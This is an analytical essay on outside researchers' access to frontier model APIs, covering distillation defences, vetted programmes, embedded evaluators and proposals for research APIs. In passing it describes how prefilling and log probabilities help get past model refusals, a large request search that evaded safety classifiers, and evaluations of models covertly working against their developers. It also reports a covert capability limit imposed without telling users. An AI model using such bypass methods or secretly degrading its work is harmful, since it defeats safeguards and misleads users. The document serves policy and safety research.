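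Anthropic first applied the rule on 1 September, with Claude Fable 5.1, and only to accounts opened on or after 31 August, because new accounts had the highest concentration of distillation abuse. It said at the time that the rule would cover all accounts on later models. But older accounts are also exempt on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and the rule did not cover all accounts until Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. A researcher with an older account can therefore still edit conversations with Opus 5.5 and keep the reasoning.

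Customers can avoid the error by choosing to drop the reasoning. The API then removes the first block that fails the check and every later one, and Claude answers without seeing them. The response lists what the API removed. Anthropic recommends dropping the reasoning only as a stopgap, since it can make Claude generate considerably more tokens.

For some recent models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a thinking block also works only in the account that created it or a linked one. Anthropic says this protects private information if a transcript leaks, and makes it harder for distillers to continue from a new account after a ban.

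Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the techniques used in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. If so, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as much effort to collect the same amount. The figure covers a group of measures, so it doesn't show how much preserved thinking contributes.

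### What the rule changes for experiments

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Claude gives different medical advice to a user who mentioned being a nurse earlier in the conversation. The cleanest test is to change only the sentence about being a nurse and compare Claude's next replies. Under preserved thinking, the edited conversation either fails or loses Claude's earlier reasoning. If the reasoning is lost, either its absence or the change in occupation could explain a difference in the advice.

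The researcher can make the comparison fair by removing the earlier reasoning from both versions, but the test then measures a Claude that can't see its previous reasoning, unlike the one customers normally use. The researcher can instead rerun both conversations from the changed sentence onwards. This keeps the reasoning, but random differences build up between the two conversations, so the researcher needs more runs.

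Tying reasoning to an account makes replication harder. If one laboratory publishes a transcript from Fable 5.2, another can't continue it with the original reasoning. Anthropic says the request still succeeds, and the API reports the missing blocks only if the researcher has turned on an optional setting. A replication could therefore fail because the reasoning is missing, without the researcher realizing it.

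The effect can also depend on how a researcher reaches the model. OpenRouter warns that whether the API rejects an edited conversation depends on which provider serves the request.

Researchers publicly objected to an earlier restriction, introduced with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the model's system card, in which Anthropic said it would make Claude less effective at helping to develop frontier language models and would not tell users. Anthropic's main reason was that recent models could speed up their own development, but it also noted that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models.

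Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics raised concerns about the limits' effect on benchmarking and public-interest research. Others, including the researcher Nathan Lambert, said it was hard to trust a model that became less capable without notice. Anthropic apologised within days and began telling users when it switched affected requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, but The Next Web notes that the restriction remained in place.

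Disclosure solves only part of the problem for people who measure models. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score with Anthropic's safeguards active can become outdated, because the company can adjust them at any time, and that a score without them describes a model the public can't use.

These criticisms suggest that researchers would mind silently dropped reasoning more than visible errors, although they weren't about preserved thinking. When an edited conversation produces an error, the researcher can see it and decide how to respond. Dropping another account's reasoning without an error is closer to the practice that Anthropic apologised for, though Anthropic has publicly documented this behaviour.

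### Why vetting may not be enough

Anthropic handles misuse and copying separately, as Claude Mythos 5.2 shows. Mythos has looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology than Fable, and Help Net Security reports that organisations can apply for it through verification programmes. A verified security firm can therefore get help that Anthropic refuses to the public. But preserved thinking covers every Mythos 5.2 account, so the firm still can't edit a conversation and keep Claude's reasoning.

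This matters for any proposal to give vetted researchers more access. Checking someone's identity and purpose may show that they won't use a model to attack a hospital, but it can't guarantee that they will keep valuable data private. Researchers normally publish their data so that others can check it. If a university group released 100,000 complete records of Claude's reasoning, a rival could train on them without opening an account. The group would have done nothing dishonest, and the risk of it jailbreaking the model might have been close to zero.

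Limiting the number of requests could address some of this concern. The campaigns that Anthropic alleges involved more than 16 million exchanges, and finding the width of even the small ada model took up to 2 million requests. A model equality test, or a calibration study that uses log probabilities, needs about 1,000 requests at most. A quota of 100,000 requests would allow both studies but prevent copying on the alleged scale. It would be less effective at preventing the copying of reasoning, because a much smaller collection might be valuable.

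In response to the charge that these restrictions protect only its business, Anthropic says that a distilled model can gain capabilities it would otherwise lack, without the protections against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. This is plausible because safety classifiers stay on Anthropic's servers, so the distilled model doesn't inherit them, and its developer can leave Claude's refusals out of the training data. If the developer releases the model's weights, users can also remove any safeguards the developer added.

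The size of this risk is uncertain, and Anthropic's article gives no measurements of it. The classifiers should keep many of the most dangerous answers from reaching a distiller, so the student model would mainly gain general skill at reasoning and programming. The marginal risk depends on how far Claude is ahead of the open-weight models already available, and could be substantial if the gap is large.

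The safety argument is therefore strongest for restrictions on collecting reasoning in bulk from the most capable models. It hardly applies to hiding a model's width, because knowing the width gives nobody a new capability, and it is weak for restricting access to the few thousand log probabilities an auditor might need.

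## What researchers and vetted users are given today

A company can withhold a feature from the public and still give it to researchers it trusts. Anthropic and OpenAI both have programmes for outside researchers, but these mainly fund their use of the public API. The companies give much deeper access to a few organisations of their choosing.

### Free credits for the ordinary API

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is for people working on AI safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), a successful applicant normally gets $1,000 in API credits for the standard models. The programme doesn't offer access to non-public models or fine-tuning (further training on the researcher's own data). Anthropic reviews applications once a month, sometimes receives thousands in a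 week, and doesn't reply to rejected applicants.

OpenAI has a similar programme, which offers applicants up to $1,000 to spend within 12 months on any publicly available model, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Applicants must be actively affiliated with a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research. OpenAI checks that the applicant and the institution are genuine, and reviews applications every three months.

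Neither company mentions log probabilities, prefilling or sampling controls in its description of its programme. A researcher with a grant therefore seems to get the same API as any paying customer, with the same restrictions. It is unclear whether Google unlocks any of the three for researchers.

OpenAI invites some research that is hard to do with this access. On the programme's application page, it asks how its models work "mechanistically", whether researchers can extract latent knowledge from them, and how people could misuse the API. Answering the first question normally requires a model's weights and activations. Prefilling was among the best methods that Cywiński and colleagues tested for extracting latent knowledge, but OpenAI had disabled prefilling by early 2025.

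The credits help researchers pay for substitutes. In the earlier example, estimating answer probabilities for a 1,000-question benchmark took 625 samples per question. Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5. With reasoning off, a request with 200 input tokens and 20 output tokens costs $0.0015, so the 625,000 requests would cost about $940, almost the whole grant. If the API returned log probabilities, 1,000 requests would be enough and would cost $1.50. Claude Fable 5.1 costs twice as much per token and always reasons. If its replies averaged 500 tokens, including the reasoning, the repeated sampling would cost about $16,900.

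### Exemptions, bug bounties and retired models

Anthropic's help page also describes other routes for people who need something the credits don't provide:

| Route | Who can use it | What it adds to ordinary access |
|---|---|---|
| External Researcher Access Program | Researchers on AI safety and alignment | $1,000 in credits |
| Internal approval | People already working closely with an Anthropic employee | An exemption from the usage policy |
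| Model Safety Bug Bounty Program | Jailbreak researchers who apply | Support and rewards for jailbreak research |
| Retired-model requests | Users with a special case | Some withdrawn models, at the standard price |
| Testing before release | A "very limited number" of partners | Non-public models |

An Anthropic employee has to start the approval process for the exemption, so a university group without a contact at the company can't use this route, however careful its plans are.

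Anthropic's instructions for getting access to retired models are inconsistent. When it retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, it directed researchers in its release notes to the External Researcher Access Program, but the help page says requests for retired models are separate from that programme. Anthropic says it intends to grant API access to Claude 3 Opus "liberally", but does not promise the same for every later model. *Model deprecations* acknowledges that when Anthropic retires a model, researchers lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies".

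Anthropic's closest equivalent to vetted access to API features may be its access to retired models, though it doesn't present it that way. Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 all came out before Anthropic removed prefilling and stopped letting users change the sampling settings. If these models still support both features, an approved researcher could use Sonnet 4 to repeat the prefilling experiments in *Spilling the Beans*, or test how temperature affects Opus 4.1. The help page doesn't say whether they do.

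### Research that the usage policies discourage

Researchers in both credit programmes must follow the same usage policies as other customers. Anthropic says it takes action when an organisation's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds", but doesn't say what these are. Judging accounts by their violation rate disadvantages researchers. If a large company sends 5,000 harmful prompts among 10 million ordinary ones, its rate is 0.05%, while a university laboratory that sends the same 5,000 in a 6,000-prompt jailbreak study has a rate of 83%.

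OpenAI says researchers who lose access because of safety work can appeal if they think the decision was a mistake. An appeal may help afterwards, but it doesn't let researchers find out in advance whether a planned experiment is allowed.

At least one group changed its research because of such terms. Monteuuis and colleagues at Qualcomm, who studied how randomness affects jailbreak measurements, tested only open-weight models. They wrote that systematic jailbreak tests on closed models "would likely violate the terms of service" of the companies' APIs. They also gave a scientific reason, that the undisclosed filters companies put around their models make it hard to tell which part of the system caused a result.

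They also decided against using GPT-5.2 as a judge, because they would have had to send it many harmful texts. They expected this to break the terms too, even though they wouldn't have been asking GPT-5.2 for harmful help.

They avoided jailbreak prompts even when testing whether Claude gives the same reply each time at temperature 0, because they thought sending them would breach the terms. Instead, they wrote 20 harmless prompts, such as a request for the capital of France, and sent each one 10 times. Claude Haiku 4.5's replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's matched only 58.5%. Because the prompts were harmless, the test couldn't measure how often Claude would switch between refusing and complying with the same harmful request.

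This is a single case, and many other researchers have gone ahead. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and Franco sent thousands of harmful requests to Claude in 2026. The deterrent may be stronger at large companies, whose lawyers may be more cautious. The effect is also hard to measure, because researchers who abandon a study usually don't publish their reasons. Monteuuis and colleagues say their methods will support security benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium, so their choice of models could influence more than one paper.

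Speakers at a 2024 university workshop called for legal protection for outside evaluators, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Neither credit programme provides this protection.

### What testing partners can see

Companies give a small number of testing partners access that ordinary researchers can't get. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are versions saved during a model's development. In 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, in their first joint evaluation. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, jailbreaks got the model to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

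By 2025, OpenAI's partners also included the independent evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said its testers had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final release candidates.

For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies later gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. These contain the full reasoning rather than a summary, and companies now hide them from their customers. Raw reasoning is probably more useful to someone copying a model than a few log probabilities per token, so the companies were willing to trust a vetted organisation with more sensitive data than many researchers need.

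Partners can also see unpublished documents. To review Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR used a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). This material helps METR check the company's reasoning, but it doesn't let other researchers run experiments.

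Companies also sometimes relax safeguards for tests. When Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's public models in 2025, each company turned down some protections outside the model that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. With those protections active, an ordinary researcher can't always tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the reply.

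None of these descriptions mentions log probabilities, prefilling or sampling controls. Partners may still have access to some of them, particularly when they test internal model versions that don't run behind the public API. Other researchers have no published offer of such access to apply for.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators, outside staff who work inside a company with about the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that later that month, executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and, according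 to Reuters, doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model isn't enough. It says such tests couldn't have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Log probabilities and prefilling wouldn't reveal gaps in those procedures, so better API access can't replace evaluators embedded in the company.

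Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), said that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would lead the work, although no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic pays Accenture itself but says pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and an open letter from evaluators had opposed significant commercial ties of this kind, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

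METR's arrangement with Anthropic is further along. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which also describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

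| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator Reuters names |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Evaluators in the second and third tiers can publicly challenge redactions, as long as they don't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Complete lists of logits would reveal the model's width, which is part of its architecture, so Anthropic might withhold them even from METR. This is no reason to withhold the few log probabilities per token that METR would need for a calibration study.

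OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will study alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
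- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets the access OpenAI thinks its assessment needs rather than employee-level access. The agreed access is still deep. METR can sample from checkpoints and design its own experiments to bring out bad behaviour. Goodfire will study the models' internals, and with such white-box access it could also calculate log probabilities and prefill replies.

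Few people are involved. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR has six at Anthropic. These teams couldn't run all the studies that outside researchers currently do through APIs, even if that were their job.

### What deeper access costs an evaluator

Researchers who use a public API can usually publish their findings without asking the company first, but evaluators who see confidential information have less freedom. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two unnamed people, that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

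In an earlier trial under strict conditions, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI had someone accompany them, and they used its devices, which never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

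Newer agreements give evaluators more room to explain what they couldn't publish, but still restrict which findings they can publish. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Redactions can also make a study harder to check. In November, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic is developing its models, based on internal benchmark scores and staff interviews. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others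 speed up too. METR's analysis was separate from the embedded programme, but evaluators in that programme will face the same conflict.

The need to be invited back can influence evaluators even when the developer has no formal veto. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was planned as two days at OpenAI but took six. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had influenced some of their decisions in writing and redacting the report.

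Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

These problems are much smaller when a researcher only needs an extra API feature. A table of log probabilities from GPT-6 Astra would contain no staff interviews or source code, and other researchers with the same feature could repeat the measurement. A company could therefore give this access to more people without negotiating over every report, except where the data would help someone copy the model.

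### Vetted access for cybersecurity

Security researchers need models to find and exploit software flaws so that they can be fixed, but criminals could use the same help. Anthropic therefore offers vetted users Mythos, a model with looser safeguards. On 1 September 2026, it released Claude Mythos 5.1 to participants in Project Glasswing, its vetted-access programme for cybersecurity, and Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone else. OpenAI has trusted-access and Daybreak programmes for similar work.

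Vetting changes what help the model will give, but Anthropic's release notes describe nearly the same API for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. The two models have the same price and context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and both always reason. Customers can't force either one to use a particular tool. In the previous generation, even an organisation that Anthropic trusted with more help on cyber attacks couldn't prefill Mythos 5's replies.

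A programme like OpenAI's wouldn't automatically restore API features either. If OpenAI relaxed GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards for a verified user, it would still have to change the API separately to return log probabilities.

If a company trusts some outsiders with weaker cyber safeguards, it would be inconsistent to argue that no outsider can safely be given these features. Prefilling and log probabilities make it easier to get past a model's refusals, and a model with weaker safeguards already refuses less. For a security firm that already has Mythos, prefilling might add little risk of cyber attacks, though it could add more risk on subjects where Mythos still refuses. The companies may have other reasons for withholding the features, such as protecting their models from copying.

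Anthropic already varies what its API allows from one account to another. It labels accounts that are exempt from its usage policy, and it at first applied its check on edited conversations only to accounts opened after a certain date. It should be able to allow custom temperatures for selected accounts in the same way. Prefilling might take more work on a model that always reasons before it replies.

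### When a vetted user loses a key

Vetting users doesn't guarantee that they will keep their access secure. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's account. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. METR is among the most closely vetted organisations in the field, so companies should expect keys to be stolen from small university groups too.

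The more organisations have access, the more likely it is that at least one will have its key stolen. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of this in a given year (an invented figure), the probability of at least one theft is about 6% for six organisations, 39% for 50 and 99% for 500. A company that opens a feature to hundreds of research groups should plan for a stolen key, because it can't rely on the initial check to prevent one.

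The harm from a stolen key depends on what access it gives and how soon the company notices. A key to a model with weak cyber safeguards lets a thief ask for help with an attack immediately, whereas a thief with access to log probabilities still has to develop a jailbreak and, on the most dangerous subjects, get past the safety classifiers. In both cases the company can cancel the key, which it couldn't do with stolen weights. It can also limit requests and keep records of them. Anthropic stores requests to Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 for 30 days unless it expressly authorises an exception, so it could trace some misuse afterwards.

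This suggests that companies could vet applicants less strictly for access to log probabilities than for help with cyber attacks. OpenAI already confirms applicants' affiliations before it gives them credits, and a similar check might be enough for a calibration study limited to a few thousand requests. It would be too weak for access to raw reasoning or for prefilling without safety classifiers. Checking applicants could still be a serious obstacle, since Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month for credits and might receive more if it also offered features that nobody can buy.

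## Proposals for a research API and the objections to them

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposed that AI companies build "research APIs" that would give trusted researchers more features than the commercial interface.

They wanted each researcher to get only the access their project needs. To find out what projects need, they counted the kinds of access used in published papers and interviewed researchers.

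### What researchers use and what they ask for

Bucknall and Trager sort access into five categories:

| Category | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Collect replies automatically, see logits or probabilities, choose how the model samples |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further, with standard or custom methods |
| Inspecting | Read the model's parameters, activations and gradients (which show how training would change the parameters) |
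| Modifying | Change parameters or activations and see what happens |
| Meta | Learn about the training data and design, or use earlier and related versions of the model |

Log probabilities and sampling controls both belong to sampling, the shallowest category. Prefilling isn't in the taxonomy, perhaps because it was easier to get in 2023, when OpenAI's older Completions endpoint still continued any text a customer supplied.

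They began the count with safety papers that five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published since 2020. They then added papers that cited these, and kept 66 that met their relevance criteria.

| Who wrote the paper | Own organisation's model | API | Open-source model | A combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 26 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Universities | 1 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
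| Firms and universities together | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Independent researchers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers at firms mostly studied models their employers had built, while academics mostly used open-source ones. The search started from five organisations' own papers, so it probably overstates the firms' share of safety research. None of the 19 papers on alignment or the 25 on interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings) relied on an API alone. Papers on robustness made the most use of logits and probabilities, but there were only seven. The count is therefore better evidence of demand for fine-tuning and model internals than for log probabilities.

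A count of published papers also leaves out the studies that researchers gave up. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers, and seven, all based mainly at universities, said access often decided whether a project went ahead. One said their laboratory had chosen other projects to avoid the limits on access. The sample is small, and researchers have an interest in asking for more access, but the interviewees described specific decisions.

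Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about the models they were testing. Bucknall and Trager cite *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 essay in which janus, a pseudonymous writer, attributed a model's odd behaviour to training with human feedback. After publishing it, janus learned that the model hadn't been trained that way. A line in the API documentation would have prevented this mistake, whereas access to log probabilities wouldn't have.

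Some interviewees said they could still do a lot of useful evaluation with plain sampling. This weakens the case for a research API, at least for the evaluations people were doing in 2023. But they also complained about the cost of generating enough text for statistically significant results. Log probabilities can reduce that cost.

The research API that Bucknall and Trager recommend would offer:

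- information about each model's size, training data and fine-tuning
- logits, and a choice of sampling algorithms and settings
- continued access to older versions
- fine-tuning
- families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

It would not let researchers read or change the model's internals, which Bucknall and Trager consider too sensitive for methods that are still immature.

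They want output probabilities partly because researchers need them to calculate perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σₜ log pₜ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.83. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. To measure perplexity on a text of their choice, researchers need log probabilities for tokens they supply, as in the contamination test.

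### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who see only outputs will miss serious problems. Auditors cannot test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their tests miss rare failures such as jailbreaks and hidden triggers. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

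The paper's argument mainly supports much deeper access than log probabilities, including access to weights, activations, fine-tuning and internal documents. In its table of audit techniques, output probabilities add only one technique, a type of attack, to those a black-box auditor can already use. The table omits calibration and contamination tests, so the paper understates what researchers can do with log probabilities alone.

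Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Such access doesn't expose a company's trade secrets, the same test still works after the company changes how it trains its models, and the evidence clearly comes from the system under audit. But they accept that black-box access isn't always enough, and name log probabilities as one possible addition. They therefore disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest.

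Cen and Alur propose deciding how much more access is necessary by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis represents a legal presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. For example, if a company claims that its model fails less than once in 10,000 replies and an auditor collects 30,000, a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 would produce three failures on average. At the usual 5% significance level, the company needs zero failures to prove its claim if the law presumes that the model is unsafe, while the auditor needs at least seven to disprove it if the law presumes that the model is safe. With one to six failures, the side with the burden of proof loses.

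An auditor who can make only 3,000 requests can't confirm the claim from text alone, because a model that fails once in 10,000 replies would have a 74% chance of showing no failures. The framework would then justify asking for log probabilities, provided that a few tokens decide whether a reply counts as a failure.

### Protecting researchers or opening the features to everyone

Some researchers have the access they need but fear losing it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, say they know of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, although they withhold most of the details to protect the researchers. They ask companies for two commitments:

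- **A legal safe harbour.** The company promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company promises not to suspend their accounts for that research, and offers an appeal if it does so by mistake.

Under the proposal, a company could not decide alone what counts as good faith, as Meta and Anthropic could under their policies at the time. Malicious users would gain little, because the legal promise would depend on what they did with the model, and they would have to justify their conduct afterwards. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to some academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal.

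A safe harbour might have persuaded Monteuuis and colleagues at Qualcomm to test closed models, which they avoided partly because of the companies' terms, but it wouldn't have given them log probabilities or control over temperature. Longpre and colleagues recognise this limit and describe their technical safe harbour as a precondition for broader research, whatever depth of access a company offers.

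The article that O'Reilly reprinted proposes instead to restore the features for everyone. Companies would add an advanced endpoint alongside their ordinary ones. Developers could prefill replies, stop them partway, branch them, and restrict the output to any format they specify. They would also see the full reasoning, with the 20 most likely tokens at each step. The author points out that OpenAI and Google already maintain more than one endpoint each.

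Giving everyone access would avoid most of the problems with vetting. Nobody would have to apply, and anyone could repeat a published experiment. But attackers would have the same access as researchers, so safety classifiers would have to stop most of the added misuse. Showing everyone the full reasoning would also remove one of the companies' main protections against distillation. The proposal would be easier to defend if it kept the models' reasoning hidden.

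### Graded access for outside evaluators

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 focus on professional evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide how much access these evaluators get, and often limit them to a black-box API. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) proposes that national authorities accredit evaluators, who could then get deeper access under technical and legal safeguards. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, requires that evaluators have enough access to assess what the evaluation covers, but doesn't specify which features they need.

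Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, are more specific:

| Level | Main forms of access to the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replies, full reasoning, training checkpoints, versions that don't refuse, classifiers switched off | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Everything in level 1, plus log probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning and the classifiers' responses | Large increases in capability |
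| 3 | Everything in level 2, plus activations, gradients, complete logits and direct access to the classifiers | Releases that depend on the evaluation's results |

They say log probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation period, because evaluators need fewer samples. The variance of a benchmark score has two parts:

variance = (V + W) / n

The variance of a model's measured accuracy on n questions is (V + W)/n. V is the variance, across questions, of the model's probability p of answering correctly, and W is the average of p(1 − p), the noise from drawing one answer per question. If p is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half, V is 0.04 and W is 0.17. An evaluator who can read p directly removes W, so 190 questions give the same precision as 1,000 would from text alone. This works best for short answers without reasoning.

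Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 "clearly within reach" for companies and unlikely to pose significant security risks. The main risk they associate with log probabilities is that evaluators could work out details of the model's architecture. Companies could reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and using confidentiality agreements.

The levels rank access mainly by how much of the system it reveals, which is an odd order if the aim is to prevent misuse. An evaluator at level 1 could use a model that refuses nothing, with the classifiers switched off, but couldn't see the ordinary model's log probabilities. Ranking access by how much harm a dishonest evaluator could do would probably put log probabilities first and the unrestricted model later.

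Prefilling isn't in any of the three levels, and a version that doesn't refuse is only a partial substitute for it.

| Proposal | Who would get access | Log probabilities | Prefilling | Sampling controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research API (Bucknall and Trager) | Approved researchers | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Safe harbour (Longpre and colleagues) | Anyone researching in good faith | No change | No change | No change |
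| Advanced endpoint (O'Reilly) | All developers | Yes, top 20 | Yes | Control over format; temperature not mentioned |
| Level 2 (Charnock and colleagues) | Outside evaluators | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |

### The argument for vetted access

The case for giving these features only to vetted users has four premises:

1. The research is valuable and needs features that the public can't have.
2. Most misuse comes from users whom nobody has vetted.
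3. Vetting can separate researchers from attackers.
4. Companies can bear the cost.

The evidence supports the claim about valuable research better for some studies than for others. Text-only methods are enough for some calibration work, but not for measuring rare answers or for checking whether a current Claude model notices an altered opening. A company could reasonably ask applicants to explain why text-only methods won't work for their study.

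Most misuse almost certainly comes from unvetted users, but this does not show that vetted users are safer. Suppose a million ordinary customers include 10,000 attackers, and 500 vetted users include five. Unvetted users make up 99.95% of the attackers, yet 1% of each group is malicious, so vetting has not lowered the share of attackers. The risk of giving vetted users access depends on how likely an approved user is to misuse the feature and how much harm that user could do with it, but none of these proposals measures either.

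The most important of the four premises is that vetting works. Suppose 1,000 people apply, ten of them attackers, and the check rejects 90% of attackers and 10% of honest applicants. It admits 891 researchers and one attacker, and turns away 99 researchers. A stricter check might stop the last attacker but would probably reject many more researchers. A stricter check could be worthwhile for access to a model without cyber safeguards, but it would be harder to justify for access to log probabilities on a model whose classifiers stay on.

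A thief can also steal an honest user's key. Bucknall and Trager concede that more access gives intruders more ways in. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what the evaluator needs, and logs of what each user did. In the earlier example of 50 organisations, having each account expire after six weeks would cut the yearly chance of at least one theft from 39% to about 6%, assuming the risk is spread evenly over the year.

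Limits on the number of requests are less reliable here. A quota of 5,000 would have stopped the 660,000-request search that got past Anthropic's classifiers. But attackers also need fewer requests when they have log probabilities, so a quota large enough for a calibration study might be large enough for a jailbreak search. Companies would therefore have to keep the classifiers on and check the logs for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of small changes to one harmful request. A robustness study can produce the same pattern, so someone would need to compare the logs with the approved research plan.

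Secure facilities would offer more protection. Tlaie and Farrell prefer evaluations on the company's premises but consider them unfeasible for now. Evaluators could also work remotely through secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments that keep each side's data private. Charnock and colleagues note, however, that all parties must still be online at the same time. These measures make sense for weights and activations but would be excessive for log probabilities, which a company can share without the model leaving its servers.

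### Who decides and who is left out

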